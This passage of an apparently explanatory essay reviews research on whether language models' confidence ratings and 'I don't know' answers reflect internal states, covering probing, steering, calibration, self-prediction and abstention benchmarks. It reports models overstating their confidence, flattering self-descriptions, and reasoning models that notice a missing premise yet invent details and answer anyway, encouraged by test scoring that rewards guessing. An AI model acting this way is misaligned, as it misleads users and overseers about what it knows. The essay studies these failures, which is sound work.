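Reading the probabilities directly avoids the random draw but requires a rule for converting token probabilities into confidence in a claim. Suppose someone asks whether the bridge opened in 1931, and the model gives "Yes" 0.55, "yes" 0.10, "Absolutely" 0.05, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant tokens 0.08. Counting only "Yes" gives 55%, which arbitrarily ignores other ways of agreeing. Including those gives 70%, but "No" has only 10%, so the model's confidence in the claim and in its denial would add up to only 80%. Dividing by the total for agreement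 and disagreement gives 87.5%, but this discards "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 70% chance of agreeing outright. The probabilities also change when the experimenter rephrases the question.

Given these objections, we can't assume that any reading measures credence. Some reading may still be close enough to be useful, depending on what happens inside the model.

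### How Gemma arrives at its rating

Keeling and Street's 2024 critique of measurement leaves out methods for examining the model's internals. Kumaran and colleagues ran several tests of this kind, including the swap experiment on Gemma 3 27B. Their cached hypothesis is that the model retrieves a stored assessment, and their just-in-time hypothesis is that it works out its confidence only when it writes the rating.

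Gemma's processing at each token can use only the text up to that point, and the design relies on this limit. In the main prompt, the question and answer come first, then a line break, then the request for a rating. Activity at the line break therefore cannot depend on the request. If altering that activity changes the rating in the expected direction, an assessment was already present before the request.

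The team first altered the model's activity at the line break by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to that activity. They obtained the pattern by subtracting average activity on 25 answers that Gemma had rated "No chance" from average activity on 25 it had rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern could not simply encode correctness. Adding the pattern at the line break raised ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon where Gemma writes the rating worked best in later layers, 30 to 35, as one would expect if information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

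In the patching test, which scrambled the answer, restoring the original activity in a single layer at the line break recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring it one token later recovered none. The swaps between high-confidence and low-confidence questions showed that the line break held information besides the content of the answer.

Finally, the team blocked attention, which lets processing at one token draw on another. Blocking the colon from drawing on the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. This counts against the just-in-time hypothesis. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared in earlier layers. This order fits information moving from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

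With the longer prompt, however, blocking the direct path from line break to colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Even with the short prompt, blocking the direct path left most ratings unchanged, which also points to other routes.

The main pattern recurred with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It held only partly in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Overwriting the activity at the line break had no effect in that model, but patching and swapping still did. Information about confidence built up through the written reasoning and was still available from other tokens when the line break was overwritten.

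The team used probes to predict Gemma's ratings and find out what the assessment contains. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Gemma produces the answer's first token from the activity at the colon just before the answer, but steering, patching and overwriting that activity had no effect on the rating. Gemma's stated confidence is therefore largely separate from the process that selected its answer.

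Kumaran and colleagues call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. The ratings also depended on the prompt. Gemma rated the same answers in two runs, one with the rating instructions before the question and one with them after the answer, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63. Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference.

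The claim that Gemma makes the assessment automatically while answering also goes slightly beyond what the experiments tested. In the rating runs, Gemma read an answer from an earlier run, after an opening line that said a previous answer would follow. That line may have led Gemma to assess the answer. The experiments do show that Gemma makes the assessment before any explicit request for it, and that the assessment helps to cause the rating.

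### Components that push ratings up

A report can have a cause inside the model and still be badly distorted. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence ratings in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with the correct ones and measured the change in the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They then focused on the cases where the replacement sharply reduced that preference.

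In these cases, removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections between the model's components eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high ratings. Many of the same components were involved whichever set of questions the team used, which suggests a general tendency to write high numbers rather than a reaction to one subject.

A further test suggests that these components favour whatever answer the model gave, almost regardless of whether it is true. For example, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", when the correct answer was "politician". Across the questions tested, replacing the model's answer with the true one reduced the preference for high ratings by 8.5 points on the team's scale. The reduction was 7.7 points with another wrong answer of the right type, such as "priest", and 8.7 with an irrelevant phrase, such as "board game".

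The researchers selected these cases because substitution lowered confidence, so the result doesn't describe all of the model's behaviour. In another group of cases, the true answer raised confidence. The ten most important components in those cases didn't overlap with the first ten. These models therefore also have some components that can favour a true answer over their own wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the inflation by steering. On one set of questions, a moderate adjustment cut Llama's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. A stronger adjustment cut the calibration error further, to 0.020, but the Brier score rose to 0.161. Along with the bias, it had evidently removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

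These findings are compatible with a stored assessment like the one in Gemma. A model might assess its answer and then write a rating higher than that assessment supports. Neither study tests this directly. If it is right, "95%" could be a false statement of the model's confidence even though that confidence helped to cause it.

### From a rating to a degree of belief

The state that causes Gemma's ratings could be a credence, meaning a degree of belief that the answer is true. It could also be an estimate of how well the answer suits the question, or of how a marker would grade it. The researchers identified the state by comparing answers with high and low ratings, which can't distinguish these possibilities. Besides affecting ratings, a credence in a claim should influence choices, respond to evidence, and fall as confidence in the claim's denial rises.

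*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by an overlapping team, tests whether a model's confidence predicts when it abstains. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with no way to abstain and later with abstention as a fifth option. The researchers measured confidence in the first round, both from the probability of the chosen option and from a written rating, and used it to predict later abstention. When GPT-4o's probability-based confidence was ten percentage points higher, the model was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Question difficulty added little to the prediction once the researchers accounted for confidence.

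In a steering experiment on Gemma, the abstention rate was 66.5% when the researchers steered the model toward lower confidence and 7.0% when they steered it toward higher confidence. This is weaker causal evidence than it appears, because the design built in part of the result. The researchers derived the pattern they used for steering by comparing questions on which the best answer was far more probable than the option to abstain with questions on which the gap was smaller. The pattern may therefore encode a preference for answering over abstaining, in which case adding it would reduce abstention even if it had nothing to do with belief.

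The written ratings provide cleaner evidence. They correlated only weakly with the probability-based measure, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other. A rating that the model gave in a separate exchange therefore carried information about whether it would later abstain, beyond the information in its answer probabilities.

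In another round, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first round still helped to predict when they would abstain. Similarly, a person's choices depend on how sure she is and how much she minds being wrong, which are the roles Keeling and Street give to credences and preferences. This result makes it more plausible than it was in 2024 that models have credences. But declining to answer is close to reporting low confidence, and a state that affects both may affect little else. The experiments also did not test whether a model's confidence in a claim is consistent with its confidence in the claim's denial.

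### A truth condition for one report

Yona and colleagues propose a standard for such reports that doesn't depend on whether models have credences. On their definition of faithfulness, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it would probably give a conflicting one. Both describe how the model is disposed to behave, so they can be true of a machine in the way that "this glass is fragile" can be true of a glass.

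This gives a single report a truth condition. Suppose the model writes "1931, about 70% sure", and an experimenter asks the same question 20 more times. If 14 of the new answers are 1931, the report was faithful. If all 20 are 1931, the report understated the model's consistency. Both verdicts hold whatever year the bridge actually opened. Twenty repetitions give only a rough test, because the share of matching answers has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which falls to about two with 400 repetitions.

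Calibration does not establish that a model's confidence reports reflect a state inside it. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "70%" and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If asked repeatedly, it would give the same answer every time on half of the questions, but would repeat its answer only 40% of the time on the other half. Each report is then 30 points away from the consistency of the answer it accompanies, but the totals don't reveal this because the average consistency is also 70%.

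The definition changes what the user learns. She asked about a bridge, but under this definition "I am 70% sure" describes what the model would write in other conversations. That helps her with the date only if consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. This is often the case, but a model can also be consistently wrong, as it is in the confident errors that Yona and colleagues call honest mistakes.

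Current models meet this standard badly, mostly because they word answers decisively even when those answers would change on another attempt. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which models that reason in writing express their confidence better, even though such models can also make more factual errors. If so, a model's ability to signal doubt can improve without its knowledge of the facts improving as much.

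Yona and colleagues argue that a model can in principle be faithful because it contains everything the report has to match. A model with an internal confidence of 0.6 only has to detect that figure and choose suitable words. The experiments on Gemma suggest why this is harder than it sounds. The variation in a model's answers comes from its output probabilities, but Gemma's ratings drew mainly on a separate assessment that had little to do with those probabilities. A model could report that assessment accurately and still be unfaithful. Prompting or training might connect the assessment to the probabilities, but the two do not seem to be closely connected by default.

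### Whether variation measures doubt

A person who is 70% sure that a bridge opened in 1931 will answer 1931 every time she is asked for her best guess, not just seven times in ten. Her doubt shows in what she would bet and in whether she looks the date up. A model's answers vary because a program draws them at random, and at a temperature near zero they would hardly vary. If a faithful report had to match that variation, the model would then have to say "I am certain", although it had learned nothing new about the bridge.

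Variation therefore displays, at most, probabilities that express doubt, and Keeling and Street's settings are meant to display them without distortion. But the probabilities can be spread across several answers for other reasons. If a third of the web pages about the bridge give 1928, a model trained to predict text may give that date a probability of one third simply because that is how often writers give it. The writers' disagreement is some reason to doubt the date, but a model could reproduce it without weighing which writers were right.

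Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. Suppose the town has two old bridges, and the model would reliably give 1931 for one and 1868 for the other if the user named them. Asked only about "the old bridge", it gives each date half of the time. Because the answers conflict, a faithful model would have to say that it is uncertain, even though it can reliably date both bridges. A single figure for variation cannot distinguish "It depends on what you meant" from "I do not recall". Yona and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want models to make the distinction.

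Yona and colleagues report growing evidence that the later training used to turn a model into an assistant concentrates probability on a favoured response. Suppose a model gave 1931 in 60% of its answers before this training and 95% afterwards, without learning anything new about the bridge. Its statement "I am almost certain" would have become faithful. It is hard to say whether the model has become more confident or only more repetitive, and the definition of faithfulness does not distinguish between the two.

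Still, the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to its answers in one round predicted when it abstained in another, so the variation is not mere noise. This may be only because the option to abstain wins more easily when none of the answers has much probability. Even then, the spread of probabilities would be a cause of the model's caution, and causing caution is part of what doubt does in people.

The same study gives a reason to question whether temperature 1 is the right setting. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities to match its accuracy, which required a temperature of 4.1. The adjusted figures explained more than twice as much of the variation in abstention as the original ones. The adjustment mainly spreads out figures that had bunched near certainty, so it may not add any information. But the result suggests that the share of matching answers at temperature 1 may rank the model's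 doubts roughly correctly while greatly understating them.

A model's "I am 90% sure" might then describe either of two states. Suppose Gemma writes this about the date 1931, but would repeat the date in only 12 of 20 new attempts, and the assessment stored after its answer is high. The report is false by the definition of faithfulness, but it may be true as a description of the stored assessment. Human usage does not settle which state "sure" refers to, because people's best guesses do not vary in this way. Behaviour does not settle it either, because probability-based confidence and written ratings each helped to predict when the models would decline to answer.

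## Whether a model knows its own limits or only which questions are hard

Gemma stores an assessment internally after it answers, but that assessment could be of how hard the question is rather than of what Gemma knows. A model may have learned from its training text that small-town bridges are obscure and capital cities are not. It could then report low confidence about the bridge and high confidence about Madrid, and be well calibrated, without drawing on anything specific to its own memory. In that case, its "I don't know" would mean only that models don't usually know the answer.

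In a 2022 footnote to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained to predict whether it knew an answer might instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?" The model's predicted probability of knowing the answer rose when the prompt included a relevant article, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the article would make the question easier for any model.

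### Calibrated without self-knowledge

Two hypothetical models, D and E, answer the same ten questions. Both state 80% confidence on the first five, which are easy for most models, and 20% on the other five.

| Question | Confidence of both models | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 80% | right | right |
| 4 | 80% | right | wrong |
| 5 | 80% | wrong | right |
| 6 | 20% | right | wrong |
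| 7 | 20% | wrong | right |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 20% | wrong | wrong |

Each model gets four of its five 80% answers right and one of its five 20% answers, so both are perfectly calibrated. Both also discriminate well, with an AUROC of 0.8. But anyone who knew how hard the questions were for models in general could have assigned the same confidences without examining either model. Self-knowledge would show on questions 4 to 7, where only one model is right. D gets question 4 right and question 5 wrong, so if it had self-knowledge it would be more confident about question 4, but it gives both 80%.

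Two models can also lack self-knowledge when their reports differ. Suppose models D and E rank the same ten questions in the same order, from easiest to hardest, and must say yes or no to "Can you answer this?" D says yes to the first five, while E is more cautious and says yes only to the first three. They disagree on questions 4 and 5, but D does better on one and E on the other, so D's greater confidence doesn't show which model to ask.

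### The first test, with two models

To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and the other on a single pass through it plus a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages. The team trained both to predict whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, then looked at the questions that only one of them got right.

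One model alone was right on 650 questions, and the other alone was right on 826. On the 650, the model that was right had given itself an average 46% chance of answering correctly, and the other model had given itself 41%. On the 826, the averages were 48% for the model that was right and 41% for the other. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

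The team also trained each model to predict the other's record of right and wrong answers. A model with access to its own knowledge should learn its own record more easily than another model can. On one of the two records, the model predicting itself did better, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846 for the other model. On the other record, both models scored 0.863.

### Twenty models and six benchmarks

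Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge what it can do on each question, before attempting it and beyond any signal shared across models. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics and scientific programming. In the main test, they asked each model beforehand whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as a background passage or a worked solution, and recorded a yes or a no.

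Two models can rank questions identically, as D and E do, and still disagree because one says yes more readily. An ordinary correlation would understate how alike they are, so Moran and Whiting's first analysis uses tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that each yes or no comes from a continuous signal and that a model says yes when the signal passes that model's threshold. The correlation is high when the same model says yes wherever the two differ. Factor analysis then estimates how few underlying scales could produce the correlations among all 20 models.

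A single scale accounted for 55% of the variation on general knowledge and 48% on academic subjects. Moran and Whiting conclude that models judging factual questions tend to rate the same ones as hard and differ mainly in their thresholds. The legal questions fit this pattern less well, since the first scale accounted for 36% of the variation and a second for 31%. The data on mathematics and programming violated the method's assumptions, and the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

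The thresholds were fairly stable, in that a model that readily said yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reported a similar result when models guessed an author's age. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, and a stated confidence predicted which model had given it far better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

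Moran and Whiting's second analysis, pairwise calibration, tests whether the remaining differences predict performance, so that when one model says yes and another says no, the first does better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when greater confidence doesn't predict which model will do better. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics.

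Even these small values came mostly from differences in overall ability. A weak model that answers no to everything will look well calibrated beside a strong one that answers yes to everything, although neither has assessed any particular question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark but one. The weak model's answers do correctly indicate that it is weak. But the 20 models were unreliable even in this general way, since their overall confidence was only loosely related to their overall accuracy.

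The models' shared estimates of difficulty were also rough. On general knowledge, the scale behind their confidence correlated at 0.59 with the scale behind their success. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Some fall is inevitable, because the questions vary less in difficulty once the easiest and hardest are removed. Still, the models' estimates seem to have depended partly on surface features such as length and vocabulary.

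### The exception in mathematics

The exception was the easier set of competition mathematics problems, where the average tau was 0.072 and did not shrink when the researchers compared models of similar accuracy. But almost all of the signal came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for step-by-step reasoning. The median tau for those pairs was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models, or of two models without that training, showed no significant signal.

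The explanation was that the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying yes or no, although Moran and Whiting had asked only whether they could solve it. The researchers counted a response as an attempt if it had at least three of five signs, which included phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation and a length of more than 120 words.

They conclude that these models were computing rather than assessing themselves. This follows from their definition, which requires a model to judge its abilities without using them. But an attempt is good evidence of what a particular model can do, and a person asked whether she can do a sum may also try it before answering. The lack of signal in pairs of reasoning models is more puzzling, since each model should learn something about its own abilities by trying the problem. Perhaps a wrong solution can look as finished as a right one,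 so both models say they can solve the problem. That would fit the overconfidence that nearly all the models showed on these problems.

### What the final answer left out

For one or two typical models on each benchmark, Moran and Whiting repeated the question about confidence 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict whether the model would succeed. They compared this with the share of all models that said yes when asked once. The share across models predicted success better in every case but one, which was almost a tie. On general knowledge, it predicted Claude 3 Haiku's successes with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.62 for that model's own answers.

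The researchers then built a deliberately crude classifier that used features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no, such as length and counts of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, this classifier beat the model's own answers. The largest gap was on the legal questions, where the classifier scored 0.79 and Gemini Flash's own answers scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

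The comparison slightly favored the classifier, because it had learned from graded answers and the model had not. Using only features of the legal questions, the classifier scored 0.66, and adding the model's reasoning raised the score to 0.79. The reasoning Gemini Flash wrote before its yes or no therefore contained information about its chances of success that the yes or no did not reflect.

### How much the negative result can show

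Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure of self-knowledge. Two models that both say yes may be 60% and 95% sure, but the comparison treats them as equal. In the 2022 test, the average predictions were about 47% and 41%, and many of the predictions behind both averages would have become a no in a yes-or-no format. For the pairwise test, Moran and Whiting also took only one answer per question, at temperature zero, which hides how close each model was to answering the other way. The 20 repetitions covered too few models for a pairwise comparison.

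A model may also have few strengths and weaknesses of its own to know about. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a test of capability across academic subjects was specific to individual models. The rest reflected which subjects were hard for all of them. If models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, a report based on general difficulty will be nearly as accurate as one based on self-knowledge, and the two will be hard to tell apart in an experiment.

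In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's knowledge of its own limits from the general difficulty of questions by focusing on questions where models disagree. They trained one set of probes on a model's internal activity as it processed a question, and another set on a different model's activity, to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. The three main models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Across all questions, the probes trained on the model's own activity did little or no better than the others. On factual questions that only one of two models got right, they had a significant advantage of about 5%. They had no advantage in mathematics.

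The factual advantage grew through the layers, as one would expect if the model was retrieving a memory that another model lacked. This may also explain a negative result in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), where Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict each other's success about as well as their own when they did not see an answer. Agreement between the models on an ordinary set of questions could have hidden a small private signal.

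Moran and Whiting's result is compatible with this, because they tested what models say rather than what a probe can extract. A model could contain information about its own memory without reporting it. Models do seem to report some of this information. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, stated confidence still helped predict success after controlling for outside ratings of each question's difficulty, though it added only about 0.01 to the share of variation explained.

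### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged self-knowledge is about whether models can predict their own behaviour, not whether they know if their answers are correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. In one example, a model is shown the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and has to say what the second character of its continuation would be. If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

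The researchers trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same behaviour. If self-prediction depended only on patterns in the examples, the second model should have done as well. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Training on more examples did not close the gap.

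In another experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without any questions about how it would behave. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it had evidently not just memorised a description of itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from differences in the two models' training or design rather than from introspection. Binder and colleagues partly answer this by testing pairs in both directions, which rules out one model simply being better at prediction. They suggest that a model simulates its own answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, while a second model trying to predict the first would simulate its own answer instead.

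That would also explain the failures. Models could not predict the length of their replies or the main character of a story they would write, perhaps because they cannot simulate that much text before answering. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

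Later studies have had mixed results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models had an advantage, without any special training, on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own reply. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model, even a stronger one.

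Blandfort and Pawar found almost no advantage in asking models about themselves when the questions covered broader tendencies, such as giving in to pushback or breaking rules. Twelve model configurations saw the exact test items and predicted how often they would behave in a given way. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' actual behavior. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Newer and larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own peculiarities. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering.

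None of this transfers directly to "I don't know". A model can simulate its answer and find that it would say "1931", but whether that answer is right depends on facts about the bridge. Binder and colleagues note this difference, but think a similar mechanism could still help if the model simulates a range of answers and converts the probability of the most likely one into a statement of confidence.

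### What should count as introspection

Whether a report based on general difficulty is introspective depends on the definition of introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers from the sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

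In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a system isn't necessarily introspecting when it accurately reports an internal state that caused the report. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can report accurately that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have learned about it the same way. They propose that a process is introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

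They then tested four GPT and Gemini models on the elephant task and varied the instructions. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same text.

By this criterion, a judgement of general difficulty is not introspection, because another model can make it with as little computation. Solving a problem to see whether one can is not introspection either, because an outsider could give the model the same problem. Gemma's confidence ratings are not privileged merely because they have an internal cause. The average token probability, which anyone running the model can read, was a better guide to which of its answers were right. Song and colleagues accept Binder's result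 as evidence of privileged access in larger models after training.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, in addition to having privileged access to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be very reliable without monitoring itself in that sense. They don't count self-simulation as strong introspection either, because a model can run through its answer and extract a property without representing anything about itself.

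### True reports without privileged access

These criteria concern how a model arrives at a report, but a report can be true however the model arrived at it. Someone can say "I don't know how many hairs I have on my head" without searching her memory, because she knows that nobody counts their hairs and that she is no exception. Her statement about herself is true, and she has good grounds for it. Likewise, if a model lacks the name of the bridge's designer, its "I don't know" is true even if it gave that answer only because models rarely retain such names.

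An estimate of how hard a question is for models in general is weak evidence of what a particular model knows, as becomes clear when that model differs from its peers. If D and E both answer question 6 with "I don't know", the statement is false of D, which would have given the right answer, and true of E. Both relied on the same estimate of difficulty, so E was right partly by luck. Each statement is still about the model that wrote it, because "I" refers to that model, even though the evidence behind both statements is about models in general.

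This distinction matters little to most users, because a question that is hard for models in general is probably hard for theirs. It matters more to someone choosing between two models, and to anyone whose model is unusual. Suppose the museum trains its chatbot on the town archive, which names the bridge's designer. If the chatbot still judges questions by how hard they are for most models, it will keep saying "I don't know" when asked for a name it could now supply.

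## Whether models say they do not know when they do not

A chatbot that says "I don't know" about a name it could supply understates what it knows. The more familiar failure is answering when it does not know. How often this happens depends on why the model lacks the answer, which is why measurements of it appear to conflict.

### Why an answer can be missing

Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot who designed the town's old bridge. The town archive names the designer, but the model never learned the name. If it answers "I don't know", that statement is true, though it might be false coming from another model. The same holds if she asks who the mayor is and the town has elected a new one since the model's training ended.

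She then asks how many people crossed the bridge on the day it opened. Nobody counted them. The model can truthfully answer "I don't know", but "Nobody knows" would be a better reply because it would save her a trip to the archive.

Other questions leave out something the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The model may know everything relevant about the drug and still be unable to answer, because the owner has not said what the dog weighs. "I don't know" is true here too, but asking for the weight would be more helpful.

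A question can also assume something false. If the visitor asks why the town pulled the bridge down in 1950, and the bridge is still standing, answering "I don't know" suggests that the town did pull it down. The answer may not even be true, because there was no demolition and so no reason for it that the model could fail to know. A model that knows the bridge is standing should say so.

A model's "I don't know" reveals something specific to that model only when it lacks a fact that somebody else has. Noticing a missing detail or a false premise requires understanding the question, which any careful reader could do without examining their own memory. The best-known test of abstention consists mostly of faulty or unanswerable questions, whereas the leaderboards that rank current models use questions about obscure facts, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

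### A test of unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, along with ordinary questions that it should. They sorted the reasons for abstaining into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, the user's intention is unclear, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. Only the last reason depends on which model is answering.

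For three of the datasets, the researchers took problems from standard mathematics and science tests and deleted everything before the final question. They defined abstention broadly, counting caveats and partial answers that pointed out what was missing, so a model failed only if it answered as though nothing were wrong. A small language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

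The 20 models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and several sizes of Llama, varied widely in how well they abstained. Some abstained almost every time on a set of questions that nobody can answer, but some almost never did on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well, on average, as the version with 8 billion. Greater accuracy did not reliably help either, since the more accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing information but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

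The most surprising result was that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models from which developers had made them. It was lower even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models write for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

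Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and o1 gave mixed results when its reasoning effort varied. But the researchers found a similar effect in Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention.

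### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

The reasoning models often wrote that something was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for where this goes wrong. They gave five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematics problems made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key figure. They told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information.

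Even so, the weakest of the five models abstained on only 17% of the unsolvable problems and the best on 54%. In some of the failures, the model invented what it needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In the rest, it kept reasoning without settling on an answer until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. For example, when one problem used an undefined operation, ⊗, the model repeatedly noted that the problem might lack information and then tried another interpretation.

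Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, this could produce a correct "I don't know". They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and a high proportion of the explanations were correct. This second test is weaker than it looks because the request reveals that the problem has a flaw, which makes the flaw easier to find.

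The team also trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether the problem it was working on was solvable. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly passed 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes read activity from the model's own written reasoning, so they may partly have been detecting remarks such as "the problem doesn't say". Either way, the information was available before the model answered.

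The strongest evidence that the models could have used this information comes from an intervention by Liu and colleagues. They monitored the models' internal activity for signs that a problem was unsolvable and steered the models towards abstaining when those signs appeared. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one percentage point. If the monitoring had detected only difficulty, that accuracy would probably have fallen further.

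"Err knowingly" is still too strong. At the points where the team interrupted them, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in the attempts that failed than in those that ended in abstention. They seem to have detected the flaw, but without enough confidence to stop. Their final statements left out something they had already computed, as did those of Gemini Flash on legal questions, where the model's written reasoning predicted its success better than its yes or no did.

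### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers score tests leads models to answer even when they suspect they cannot. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A student taking such a test should never leave a blank, and a model that developers tune to do well on these tests will likewise learn to guess.

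The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −c. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−c) = q − c(1 − q).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when q is greater than c/(1 + c).

With c = 0, the threshold is 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random has about one chance in 365 of being right, and should still answer. With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so a model that is 70% sure that the bridge opened in 1931 should say "I don't know".

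Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and the other guesses. If wrong answers lose no points (c = 0), the abstaining model scores 60 and the guessing model scores 68 on average. If each wrong answer loses three points (c = 3), the abstaining model still scores 60, but the guessing model averages −28, because it loses 96 points for its 32 expected mistakes. The models know the same facts, so which one scores higher depends only on the marking scheme.

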